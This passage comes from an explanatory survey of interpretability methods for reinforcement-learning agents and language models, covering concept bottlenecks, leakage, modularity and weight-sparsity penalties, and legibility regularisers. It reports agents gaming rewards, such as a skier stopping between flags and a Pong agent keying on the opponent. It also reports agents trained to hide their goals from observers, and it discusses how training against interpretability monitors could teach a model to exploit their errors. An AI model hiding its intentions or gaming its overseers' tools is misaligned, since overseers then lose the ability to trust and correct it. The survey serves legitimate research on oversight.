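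They corrected this by deleting the opponent from the list of objects. The resulting agent played well whether or not the opponent was visible. Removing the cue did not lower its score in the ordinary game, which was 17.5, compared with 17.2 before.

Some corrections were harder, even with readable concepts. In Skiing, Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the distance to the next pair of flags, but the agent learned to stop between them, so they also had to add a reward for speed.

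SCoBots also have an easier task than a robot with a camera, which would have to detect objects from images. When Delfosse and colleagues simulated a faulty detector that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, the neural versions coped on every game except Kangaroo. The researchers did not give SCoBots a way to represent a maze, which an agent needs in Ms. Pac-Man. They name shallower trees as a possible next step, which suggests that the current ones are hard to understand as a whole.

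### A concept loss in a game of tag

*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) used a concept loss to train teams of robots to defend a goal by tagging attackers. Each defender had to predict whether an attacker was in range, which strategy the attackers were following, whom to pursue, and the direction and distance of every attacker.

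In simulated games with two robots a side, defenders with a hard bottleneck won 83% of the time, compared with 19% for defenders with an ordinary network. With five a side, the figures were 78% and 31%. The regularised defenders performed better, but their designers had chosen concepts that contained what a good defender needs to know, which the ordinary network had to learn from the reward.

The advantage disappeared on real robots, where the bottleneck policy won 25% of 20 games and the ordinary network 35%. The ordinary network had learned to drive in circles while constantly tagging, which worked moderately well whatever the attackers did. The bottleneck policy's concept predictions were less accurate because real robots move differently from simulated ones. When a program supplied the correct concept values throughout the game, the bottleneck policy's win rate rose to 95%. Being able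 to make this kind of correction is a practical benefit of named concepts that the ordinary network lacks.

### The cost of labels

A concept loss needs correct labels for the states the agent visits. A simulator can provide them automatically, but a person can't label millions of images. In *LICORICE*, Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) found that the standard method used 1 to 15 million labels on five tasks with image inputs. Their method used 300 to 500 on the three simpler tasks, 3,000 on Boxing and 5,000 on Pong, and still earned 99 to 100% of the maximum reward.

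LICORICE alternates between training g on labelled states and training f by reinforcement learning while g stays fixed. This helps because the policy visits different states as it learns. LICORICE skips most states because neighbouring frames look alike, and it requests labels for those on which several concept predictors disagree most. On an image version of the pole-balancing task, gathering all the labels in one round instead of four cut the reward from 100% of the maximum to 53%.

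A high return does not show that the concepts are right. In Pong, a policy trained with a simpler labelling method reached 98% of the maximum reward even though 54% of its concept values were wrong. Many of those errors may have been small, since the test required an exact match among up to 704 possible values. Still, f can learn to compensate for a consistently wrong value, while a person who reads that value will be misled.

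Ye and colleagues also tried using GPT-4o, a 2024 model that accepts images, to label the concepts. It mislabelled 30% and 13% of concepts in two grid worlds, where the agents earned 83% and 88% of the maximum reward. On the other three tasks, the agents earned less than 25% of the maximum. Newer models may well label more accurately.

### Concepts from language and vision models

In *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025), AI models choose the concepts as well. One model lists the features that matter in an environment, such as the position of the next gate in Skiing, and another writes code to extract them from images. Because this code is about 20,000 times slower than a small vision network, the researchers trained such a network on 7,000 images to reproduce the code's output. A decision tree then learned to act on the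 features. In Skiing, a grid world and simulated motorway driving, it got nearly as much reward as a network that worked directly from the images.

The method needs no hand-labelled images, although the researchers adapted some of the code by hand. They checked the vision network against the generated code, not the true positions. They did not directly test whether people understood the result.

*GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's concepts in a regulariser. The language model supplies a general definition of a relation such as "left of", and the agent learns its own version as it plays. A penalty called concept alignment discourages the learned version from departing too far from the general one. Some departure is useful, because "left of the ladder" matters in the game Kangaroo only if the player is on the same platform as the ladder.

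If λ is too large, the agent must use a generic definition that may reduce its return, but if λ is too small, the meaning of "left of" can change completely. Shindo and colleagues therefore vary λ during training. In simplified versions of Kangaroo, Seaquest and Skiing, their agents matched or outperformed agents with hand-written relations, but in the full games, maximising reward sometimes conflicted with completing the intended goal. A neural policy that works from pixels also shares control with the logical rules, so the rules don't account for every action.

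### Choosing the vocabulary

An obvious objection is that someone must decide which concepts the agent may use. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a partial answer, an algorithm that picks the most useful concepts from a long list. A concept is worth keeping if the agent would otherwise confuse states that call for different actions. Let ε be the largest difference in the long-run value of any action between two states with the same concept values. The best policy that uses those concepts then loses at most:

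2ε / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 this limit is 20,000ε, so it guarantees little in practice. But in experiments, the algorithm outperformed three simpler selection methods by 5% to 159% on four of five tasks when it was allowed a quarter of the available concepts and given perfect concept predictions. It did poorly on Pong.

The algorithm can't add a concept that is missing from the list, and it is unclear whether anyone can choose the right concepts in advance. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the attackers' direction and distance from the concepts, the win rate with two robots per side fell from 83% to 23%. They raised it to 51% by giving f a side channel, a set of extra unnamed values. But they expect a policy to rely less on its concepts as the side channel gets larger, and people cannot correct unnamed values.

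### Leakage

A network can also pass extra information through a named concept, which researchers call leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of an image classifier that encodes the name of a basketball team in its value for "young", because the team helps it identify the person as male.

Suppose a hospital robot predicts the probability that a corridor is busy but has no concept for whether the lift is working. In busy corridors, g could output 0.99 when the lift works and 0.98 when it is broken. A reader would correctly conclude from either number that the corridor is busy, and the log loss rises only from 0.010 to 0.020. But f can map the two numbers to different routes. If training adjusts g to raise the return as well as to predict the labels, g may well learn to encode the lift's state in this way.

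*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses a version that rounds each prediction to yes or no before f receives it, so 0.98 and 0.99 would become identical. Another remedy is to train g only on the labels, as LICORICE does, so the return cannot reshape the concepts. SCoBots avoid this kind of leakage because they calculate relations with fixed formulas. The Pong agent shows that a policy can still use an accurate concept for the wrong purpose.

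Researchers have measured leakage mainly in supervised learning. One test in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the images and retrains the model. The labels then carry no information about the images, so a model that still predicts well must be getting its information some other way. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) instead estimates how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value would. A basic bottleneck scored 0.052 and the leakiest design 0.108. The lowest score, 0.002, was for a design that predicts the answer from the image rather than its concepts. Using this measure as a penalty might therefore produce a model that ignores its concepts. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the stability of their measure depended on the type of classifier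 they used to estimate it.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that some leakage is benign and even necessary when concepts are missing. Espinosa Zarlenga trained bird classifiers with only 22 concepts. A model that also used 500 unnamed values identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model with very little leakage. The training objective also penalised the leaky model's mistakes when it was given the correct concept values, which kept it responsive to human corrections. For each species, the leaky model relied on almost the same top five concepts as the low-leakage model.

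He argues that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage also can't fully explain its predictions if concepts are missing. The first point is fair for a bird-watcher who mainly wants the right species, but the second is less convincing for someone overseeing an agent. If an agent's actions depend only on the listed concepts, a person can in principle trace even its mistakes back to them. But most of the leaky model's extra 26 percentage points presumably come from values that nobody has named.

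## Penalties on a network's wiring

A concept bottleneck shows people which concepts go into a decision, but designers have to supply those concepts, and the network that turns them into actions can still be opaque. A penalty on wiring doesn't need predefined concepts, and makes the connections between neurons few, short or mostly confined to separate groups, in the hope that people can then work out what each part of the network does. Researchers have tried this on small reinforcement-learning policies and, with far more computation, on language models.

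### Making long connections expensive

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, trained policies whose networks split into modules, groups of neurons connected strongly to each other and weakly to the rest of the network. The idea comes from the brain, where long connections use space and energy. An artificial network has no physical layout, so Soligo and colleagues placed every neuron on a flat sheet, with one row for each layer and the neurons evenly spaced along each row.

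The penalty is a sum over all the connections in the network:

Ω = Σ log((d − dₛ)|w| + 1)

Here w is the weight of a connection, d is the distance between the two neurons it joins, and dₛ is a constant that sets how much the connection's length matters compared with the size of its weight. Neighbouring rows are one unit apart and each row is about one unit wide, so the longest connection is only about 1.4 times as long as the shortest. If dₛ were 0.9, the longest would count in the penalty as about five times as long as the shortest.

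The logarithm favours a few strong connections over many weak ones. An L1 penalty is the same for two weights of 1 as for one weight of 2. With the logarithm, if d − dₛ is 1, the penalty is 1.39 for the two smaller weights together and 1.10 for the single larger one, so dropping one connection and strengthening another can reduce the penalty.

At intervals during training, a program also tries moving the most strongly connected neurons in each layer to every other position in that layer, and makes the swap that lowers the penalty most. The swap changes which connections count as long but doesn't affect the policy's actions. Without it, a useful connection could be heavily penalised merely because its neurons started far apart. The networks separated less clearly when Soligo and colleagues left out either the swaps or the distances.

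They kept λ at zero for the first fifth of training and then raised it steadily until training was 30% complete, which gave the agent time to learn the task first. After 4 million steps they deleted the weakest weights and neurons, those below 1% of the largest in their layer, and trained for another 2 million steps without the penalty. This schedule improved the returns and the separation.

### Returns in three grid worlds

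The agents moved around small grids in three tasks. In the first, the agent had to reach a goal on a 4×4 grid while avoiding three moving obstacles. The second extended this to a 3×3×2 grid. In the third, the agent had to go to the correct one of two keys on a 4×4 grid. The policy network took the coordinates of each object relative to the agent as input and had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching its target and 0 otherwise, so its average return equalled its success rate.

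As the penalty strength λ increased, the networks split into two modules, one connecting horizontal position to the actions "left" and "right" and the other connecting vertical position to "up" and "down". The later layers separated first, while the first layer still mixed inputs. The table compares results at the lowest λ that produced modules with those from networks trained without the penalty.

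| Task | λ, approximately | Loss of return | Reduction in parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving obstacles | 0.02 | 11.4% | 90.5% |
| Moving obstacles, 3D | 0.04 | 12.5% | 96.5% |
| Go to the key | 0.02 | 0.8% | 89% |

Separating the modules barely reduced performance in the key task but reduced it substantially in the two obstacle tasks. The tasks may explain part of the difference. An obstacle blocks a move to the right only if it is in the agent's row and one column to its right, so a module that receives only horizontal positions lacks the information to determine whether the way is clear. At higher values of λ, the modules in both obstacle tasks became fully independent, and the networks relied increasingly on the position of the goal and less on the positions of the obstacles. In the key task, both modules need the input that identifies the target key, and that input stayed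 connected to both at every value of λ.

Training took a modest 17% longer on average, mostly because of the penalty rather than the swaps. The swaps could take more time in wide layers, since the program tries every position for each neuron it considers moving.

### Detecting the modules

In a network this small, people can see the modules in a picture. Soligo and colleagues wanted a method that would also work on networks too large to draw, so they adapted the Louvain algorithm, which finds communities, such as circles of friends, in any type of network. It groups nodes so that the connections inside each group are stronger than expected by chance. The strength expected by chance between two nodes is kᵢkⱼ/2m, where kᵢ and kⱼ are the total strengths of each node's connections and m is the total strength of all connections in the network.

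The standard algorithm often splits a single module of a neural network into several pieces, because each input tends to connect to many neurons and connections run only between neighbouring layers. Soligo and colleagues therefore leave the inputs out at first and later assign each to the group it connects to most strongly. They then merge neighbouring groups for as long as this raises the sum of two scores.

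One of the scores is isolation, the share of a module's connection strength that stays inside it:

I = W_int / (W_int + W_ext)

A module with internal connections totalling 18 and external ones totalling 2 has an isolation of 0.9. Treating the whole network as one module would give a perfect but useless score, so the isolation of that grouping is defined as zero. The other score compares the grouping with a second one, which groups neurons that tend to become active at the same time. It is high when neurons that are wired together also tend to be active together. Merging groups in this way raised isolation by 16.8% and the match with activity by 33.7%, averaged over all values of λ.

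### Disabling one module at a time

A picture of separate modules does not prove that they do separate jobs, so Soligo and colleagues tested what one module did by changing its parameters in a trained policy and watching 10,000 episodes. They either set every parameter in the module to −50, which was meant to disable it, or reversed the sign of every parameter, which was meant to make it give wrong answers.

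Disabling a module in the 3D task cut forward and backward moves by 83%. In a strongly penalised network for the key task, disabling the vertical module cut up and down moves by 95%. The modules were less independent in a network trained at λ = 0.02, the penalty strength that separated them with the smallest loss of return in the table (0.8%). Disabling one module in that network cut vertical moves by 91%, but disabling the other cut horizontal moves by only 42%.

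In the obstacle tasks, disabling a module made the agent succeed less often but did not raise the proportion of its actions that ended in failure. The agent lost the use of one direction but still moved sensibly in the others. Reversing a module's signs did more harm. In the key task, the ratio of successes to failures for vertical moves was 37 to 1 in the intact network, 9 to 1 with the vertical module disabled and 1 to 103 with its signs reversed.

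These interventions are better evidence about the network's computation than a tree that imitates its outputs, because they test predictions about what happens when the network is changed. However, they show only what a module controls, such as moving left or right, and not how it selects one action over the other. Soligo and colleagues suggest that changing a module's activity might reveal more than overwriting its parameters, particularly in larger networks where the modules are less independent and the rest of the network relies on a normal signal from each.

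In Soligo and colleagues' experiment with Pong, the penalty left the network with so few connections that an important one, from the position of the opponent's paddle, was easy to see. Delfosse and colleagues had found the same misleading cue with a decision tree. The network did not split into modules, since the game is too simple to need several. Soligo and colleagues then removed the opponent from the inputs and retrained the policy, with only a minor loss of performance. In an early run on the project page for *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, the network had also stopped using the ball's velocity, which a designer might want to know before changing the speed of the game.

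### Limits on scale, and a test on images

All these policies received coordinates with clear meanings, and the best way to divide the tasks was fairly obvious. The work of a robot that sees through a camera and has to open doors, avoid people and save its battery might not divide as naturally. Soligo and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and list complex environments and other types of network as the next step. They also point out that there is no formal measure of interpretability for comparing their method with others, and suggest user studies.

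Images offer a partial test of whether separation is possible when the inputs have no names. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, found that ordinary trained networks are very hard to split into separate clusters. They added an "enmeshment loss", which encourages clusters that do not interact, and trained networks to sort small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and ships. Automated measures showed that the clusters learned different and smaller circuits for the categories. (A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular job.)

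This experiment had no agent or return, so it doesn't show how much return a policy would lose if trained with this loss. Separating clusters makes each one easier to study alone, but it also penalises the network for reusing what it has learned. For example, a network can use the same fur detector to recognise cats and dogs, but if two clusters could not interact at all, each would need its own. The target key in the grid world is a small example of the same problem.

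### Language models with most weights set to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI applied a much stricter limit in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers, the usual type of network in language models, to predict the next token (a short piece of text) in Python code. This is not reinforcement learning, because the models do not act in an environment or learn from rewards.

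A hard constraint limits the L0 norm, which is the number of nonzero weights. Each training step ends by setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The limit starts loose and tightens over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. Unlike an L1 penalty, the constraint does not itself shrink the remaining weights. A milder limit on activations sets three quarters of them to zero at each point in the network.

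The motivation for the constraint is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. A neuron would then respond to several unrelated things and be hard to interpret. If each neuron has only a few connections, spreading a concept becomes harder, so the network should tend to give each concept its own neurons.

### Measuring the size of a circuit

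To test this, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds text or a set of items.

For each task, a program searches for the smallest part of the trained model that can perform it. The program attaches a switch to every node, meaning each neuron and each channel that carries information between the model's components. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activity over the training text. The program then adjusts the switches to minimise the errors on the task plus a penalty for each node left on, until the remaining circuit reaches a set loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of roughly 86%. It then counts the edges, which are the nonzero weights that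 join the remaining nodes, and takes the geometric mean of these counts over the tasks.

The circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in an unconstrained, dense model that predicted text equally well. Part of this difference comes from how edges are counted. In a dense model almost every weight is nonzero, so ten neurons that each read ten channels have 100 edges, even if most of them hardly matter. But a person tracing a circuit has to deal with those edges, so the count is still relevant. When Gao and colleagues removed the circuits and left everything else in place, performance on the tasks dropped severely.

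The researchers acknowledge that circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability, so they also studied three circuits that looked simple, spending about a day of one researcher's time on each. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early layer produces two signals. The first marks any opening quotation mark, and the second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

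### Predicting a model's mistakes

The circuit for nested lists gave stronger evidence of understanding. The model must close a simple list with one bracket and a list inside a list with two. One component detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far. Another checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

The circuit counts opening brackets by averaging over tokens, so the same number of brackets gives a weaker signal in a longer text. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens, but 0.02 among 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a simple one, and it did. They could also make it close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. The failure on long lists occurred in the complete model as well as the isolated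 circuit, and also in dense models of similar ability.

This comes closer to the insight into a network's workings that Flint found missing from tree regularisation. A tree fitted to ordinary lists could have matched the model perfectly on those lists without revealing a problem with long ones.

Gao and colleagues already knew which task to investigate when they looked for each circuit. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9, and the researchers hope that someone could find such a circuit without choosing a task first. The six channels of the bracket circuit have 283 edges, and components left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. The researchers think the bracket circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task, which an overseer would not have for behaviour that nobody has thought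 of.

### Cost, and what followed in 2026

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Gao and colleagues see room for improvement but think such models are unlikely ever to be nearly as efficient as dense ones. In reinforcement learning, the extra computation would be needed both to update the policy and to collect training data, because an agent collects that data by running its policy.

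Increasing the total number of parameters while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made models more capable and easier to interpret. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text improved the predictions and generally made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues also consider the pessimistic possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

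To avoid the drawbacks of making a capable model sparse, researchers can leave it dense and train a sparse model to mirror it. Gao and colleagues connected the two with "bridges", which translate each layer's activity from one model to the other. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change across, the dense model became much more likely to predict the other type of quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. They suggest using bridges for a narrow but important type of behaviour, such as deception. The dense model would then need no regulariser, and the sparse one would serve as a post-hoc explanation of it.

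A later paper by a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but reported evidence that the circuits do not reflect the model's true computation. The program searches for any small set of nodes that can do the task, so it might find one that does the task differently from the full model. Gao and colleagues had warned that freezing nodes at their average is an imperfect test of faithfulness. The bracket circuit is less open to this objection because it correctly predicted errors in the full model.

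*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) tests individual weights without using hand-picked tasks. A language model writes a short description of when removing a given weight changes the transformer's predictions. The weight counts as interpretable only if the description also holds for new text. In a comparison of two sparse and two dense transformers, more of the weights in the sparse models passed. This supports the sparsity constraint without relying on finding small circuits, but accurate descriptions of single weights fall far short of explaining how the weights work together.

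Measuring circuits in a policy would raise the familiar problem of changing states. A node's average activity depends on which states the agent visits, so freezing the node at that average would mean something different after the agent changed its route. In place of the 20 tasks, designers would also need pairs of similar situations in which the right action differs for a known reason. These would be easy to write for a grid world but harder for a hospital.

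### Whether a penalty is a guess about the world

A more general objection applies to both wiring penalties and readable architectures. One critic, in an online debate about training networks to be interpretable, argues that the world has its own natural divisions, and that a network that learns about the world will tend to reflect them. A designer who decides in advance that the network should be a tree, or sparse, or modular is guessing at those divisions. The critic compares this to drawing a map of New York City, and then trying to improve it, without ever looking at the city.

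The critic accepts that the world is sparse in some sense, since most things have little to do with most other things. But a designer can't infer from this whether to limit weights or activity, or which formula to use. If either choice is wrong, the network will look disordered, and the designer will know that the guess was wrong but almost nothing about how to correct it. There are far too many alternatives to try them all.

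The alternating route on the grid is a small example of a wrong guess. The designer could have seen from the large tree that something was wrong, but not that the tree lacked a test comparing x with y.

A researcher who worked on the weight-sparse transformers replied that the evidence rules out the strongest version of this view, that nobody can make progress without being almost right. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that re-describe a model's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They rest on a crude guess, so if the view were correct, they should have found random features. The researcher thinks their features are imperfect but closer to the true concepts than single neurons are. Requiring the connections between features to be sparse as well is another crude guess, and it simplified some circuits that had previously needed many interconnected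 features. Researchers can therefore add one constraint at a time, check whether the model becomes easier to understand, and continue from there.

A biologist in the same debate had spent months making a model of DNA more interpretable, with results that partly supported each side. Many neurons matched recognisable concepts. But the biologist had expected a single neuron for a known pattern of 22 DNA letters, and instead found a group of neurons, each active at one position in the pattern. A concept loss that required one value for the whole pattern would have imposed a division that the model did not use.

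*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) disputes a premise of the reply, arguing that neurons are already the natural units of a network and that researchers blamed superposition for problems with other causes. In an older image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Ordinary architectural changes, introduced to help deep layers learn, raised the share to 99–100% without a larger model or different data. In a preliminary study of a language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately, and that 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

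If he is right, networks need less help from a regulariser than the sparsity work assumes, at least for understanding single neurons. He calls his view a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. He also advises against optimising such a "cleanliness" score directly, which is what a regulariser would do. testingthewaters (2026), replying in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the work but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to their unpublished architectures. testingthewaters adds that researchers took up mechanistic interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations outside the training data. Naming what each neuron responds to on ordinary text helps with this, but it doesn't show what billions of neurons will do together in new situations.

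### Light and heavy penalties

Another participant in the debate saw a dilemma. Deep learning works because training can find whatever internal organisation suits the task, with no guarantee that people will understand it. A light penalty leaves the network almost as messy as before, while a heavy one removes the flexibility that made it capable. The participant expected that careful adjustment might still find a useful setting in between. One way out would be to discover how the world is organised and build some of that structure into the network, which might make it both more interpretable and more capable. Another would be a search method as flexible as deep learning but guaranteed to find something simple in human terms, which the participant thought deserved generous funding.

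The grid worlds show that the middle ground exists for small policies. In the key task, producing modules reduced the return by only 0.8%, although one module was only partly separate. In the obstacle tasks, it reduced the return by more than a tenth, and a heavier penalty led the network to neglect the obstacles. This difference fits the idea that a penalty does little harm where it matches the structure of the problem. Horizontal and vertical movement are nearly independent when an agent walks to a key, but they depend on each other when it has to avoid an obstacle.

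In the language models, designers can make the wiring sparser without losing ability if they use more computation. They can choose any level of sparsity, and a larger model improves the trade-off. But the useful levels need at least 100 times as much computation, which few developers would accept for a product. The researcher from the sparsity project called the published range quite pessimistic, because the team had focused on making the method work and had not tried hard to make it efficient. A readable model 100 times behind the frontier, or about one generation of GPT models, would still be very valuable for research. This is a reasonable defence of sparse models as objects of study, but it doesn't help someone who needs the deployed agent itself to be readable.

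The critic's claim that a wrong guess gives almost no information seems too strong for these two cases. Soligo and colleagues could see which tasks lost return and which inputs the modules still shared. Gao and colleagues could vary their constraints and measure the effect, and they found that some sparsity of activity improved the balance between ability and circuit size, while too much worsened it. Whether this feedback is about the right thing depends on the measure, which is where the doubts about faithfulness matter most. If small circuits can misrepresent the model, a team could keep shrinking them without getting any closer to the concepts the model uses.

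### Full understanding as a target

Recent experience at the leading laboratories suggests that it is impractical to define the penalty Ω as the share of a network's computation that nobody can explain. Such a penalty could spare the designer from guessing whether trees, modules or sparse weights make a network easier to understand, since it would favour none of them.

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks completely, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these produce behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains that the team had turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text were proving more tractable. Immediate needs had also grown,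 because Anthropic wants to find out why its models have misbehaved and because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. An overseer who reads only the text may therefore miss more. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

If specialists struggle to fully explain one finished model, no program can calculate after each training step how much of a changing network remains unexplained. Even the partial successes are too slow for this, since the circuit with nine edges took a researcher about a day. The score would also depend on the explainer's skill, so the same network could have a high penalty one year and a low one the next.

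Hubinger's sketch, in which an inspection tool supplies Ω, therefore still lacks a tool that could check everything. A designer can still penalise what a program can count, such as long connections or nonzero weights, and then test separately whether people understand the result. Tools that translate activity into text might eventually supply a richer score. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on them, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Training a model to score well on such a tool would risk teaching it to exploit the tool's errors and could make the tool less useful as a monitor, so a designer who tried this would need other inspection methods that were not used in training.

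## Penalties on behaviour that an observer cannot read

Legibility regularisation makes an agent less likely to take actions that would leave an observer unsure what it is doing. The observer sees only the agent's behaviour, like a nurse who shares a corridor with a delivery robot and has no time to work through a decision tree. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy regularization for legible behavior*, took the idea from robot planning and applied it to reinforcement learning. They call a policy legible if an observer can tell it apart from a set of other policies.

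### How the penalty works

The method needs several trained policies, one for each thing the agent might be doing, such as heading for the pharmacy, the laundry or the ward. The agent follows one of them, π_R. A program called the observer model stands in for the person watching. It starts by treating all the policies as equally likely, and when the agent takes action a in state s, it applies Bayes' rule:

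P(π_R | s, a) = P(a | π_R, s) P(π_R) / Σ P(a | π, s) P(π)

The sum runs over all the candidate policies. The penalty H is the cross-entropy between the truth, which gives π_R a probability of 1, and the observer's belief. Since every other policy has a true probability of zero, only one term remains:

H = −log P(π_R | s, a)

H is zero when the action makes the observer certain of the right policy, and it grows as the action becomes more typical of the others. Persiani, in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, a two-page version of the work, gives the resulting policy as:

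π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s,a) − αH)

Here Q is the action's long-run value and α sets the strength of the penalty, as λ does elsewhere.

Suppose action a has a value of 1.0 and leaves the observer 50% sure of the true policy, while action b has a value of 0.9 and leaves the observer 90% sure. Their penalties are 0.69 and 0.11. With α at 0, the agent picks b about 48% of the time. With α at 1, the weights are exp(0.31) = 1.36 for a and exp(0.79) = 2.21 for b, so the agent picks b 62% of the time. The two actions are equally likely when α is about 0.17, and at α = 5 the agent picks b 94% of the time.

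Unlike most regularisers, this one acts after training. It adjusts the agent's choices and leaves the network unchanged, so designers can change the observer model without retraining. However, the rule can't plan ahead for legibility, because the Q-values still come from the original policies. It therefore never favours an unclear step that would allow clearer ones later. It also scores each action separately, as if the observer had forgotten the earlier ones.

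### Coloured tunnels

In a first test on an empty 7×7 grid, the agent had a policy for each of three goals in the corners. Under the original policies, the agent walked to a wall next to the goal and then followed it. With α at 1, it chose whichever wall led to only one goal, or walked through the middle of the grid if both walls were ambiguous.

The second test used a deep network. The agent travelled along a tunnel 200 cells long and 12 wide and could see 20 cells ahead. At each step it could move up, move down or stay level. It earned 1 for each cell of its own colour and lost 10 if it hit an obstacle, which also ended the episode. Persiani and Hellström placed patches of four colours in each tunnel, so the observer had four candidate policies, one for each colour. The table gives averages over 200 episodes. The reward columns show the share of the maximum reward that the agent collected,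 or would have collected if it had been seeking the other colours.

| α | Reward, own colour | Reward, other colours | Tunnels completed | Observer's belief in the true policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 99% | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 95% | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 96% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 95% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 92% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 87% | 0.51 |

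Without the penalty, the observer's belief in the true policy was little higher than the 0.25 expected from a blind guess. At α = 1 it rose to 0.48, while the agent's reward from its own colour fell by only 5%. The agent achieved this by steering around the other colours, though nobody had programmed it to.

The crashes are more worrying than the lost reward. Persiani and Hellström report a noticeable loss of reward only at high values of α, but the share of tunnels that ended in a crash had already risen from 1% to 5% at α = 0.1. Between α = 1 and α = 5 it rose to 13%, while legibility improved very little. In some of the tunnels they plotted, a strong penalty kept the agent so far from another colour that it missed its own colour.

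These legibility scores come from the same observer model that the penalty uses, and the study had no human participants. Persiani and Hellström suggest that avoiding purple cells would also help a person work out the agent's colour. They leave harder environments, such as Atari games, to future work.

### Legibility during training

An agent can plan for legibility if the term is part of the training objective. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, did this without any observer model. Their agent maximises:

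J(π) + β I(A; G | S)

The second term is the mutual information between the action A and the goal G in a given state S, which is how much the action reveals about the goal. Calculating it means averaging the agent's policies over all the goals and measuring how far the policy for the current goal departs from that average. If there are two equally likely goals and the agent always goes left for one and right for the other, each move conveys one bit about the goal, but if it goes up for both, the move conveys nothing.

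On a 5×5 grid with goals in the two top corners, agents trained with a positive β revealed their goal with their first move. With a negative β, they went straight up for as long as they could without lengthening the route. Strouse and colleagues then trained a second agent that had to infer the goal by watching the first. The second agent took about 30% longer to reach the goal when the first was trained to hide it than when the first was trained to reveal it. With no regulariser, the time was in between, but closer to that with a revealing agent. In another game, an agent trained with a negative β took a longer route about half the time and used a master key that opened both doors, so that its choice of key did not reveal its goal.

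The same code can therefore train an agent to be clear or secretive, depending on the sign of one number. The method does not model the observer, and Strouse and colleagues point out that an observer with limited abilities might fail to decode the information. For example, a robot would score well if it paused for one second before going to the pharmacy and two before going to the laundry, but a nurse who did not know what the pauses meant could not tell from them where it was going.

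Other methods keep an observer model and reward the agent for informing it. The framework in *Teammates, Am I Clear?* uses the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal as the reward. *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) adds to the ordinary reward when an action brings the observer's belief closer to the true goal, and subtracts from it when an action moves the belief further away. In the paper's example, a leader knows which exit a pair of agents must reach and a follower has to guess. The pair needs 18 moves in total if the leader takes its shortest route, but only 16 if it takes a longer, clearer route that lets the follower take a short cut. Legibility improves performance here because the return depends on the observer's understanding.

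A bonus for clarity could lead an agent to repeat a loop in which its behaviour becomes clear and then unclear again. Liu, Pan and colleagues argue that such a loop earns nothing if the observer always has the same belief when the agent is in the same state, but this is true only when later rewards count as much as earlier ones. With a discount factor of 0.95, narrowing the gap by one unit and then widening it again earns 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. Each move in their maze carries a penalty of 0.1, which would outweigh the gain unless β were large, but other tasks may have no such penalty.

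### Behaviour that people expect

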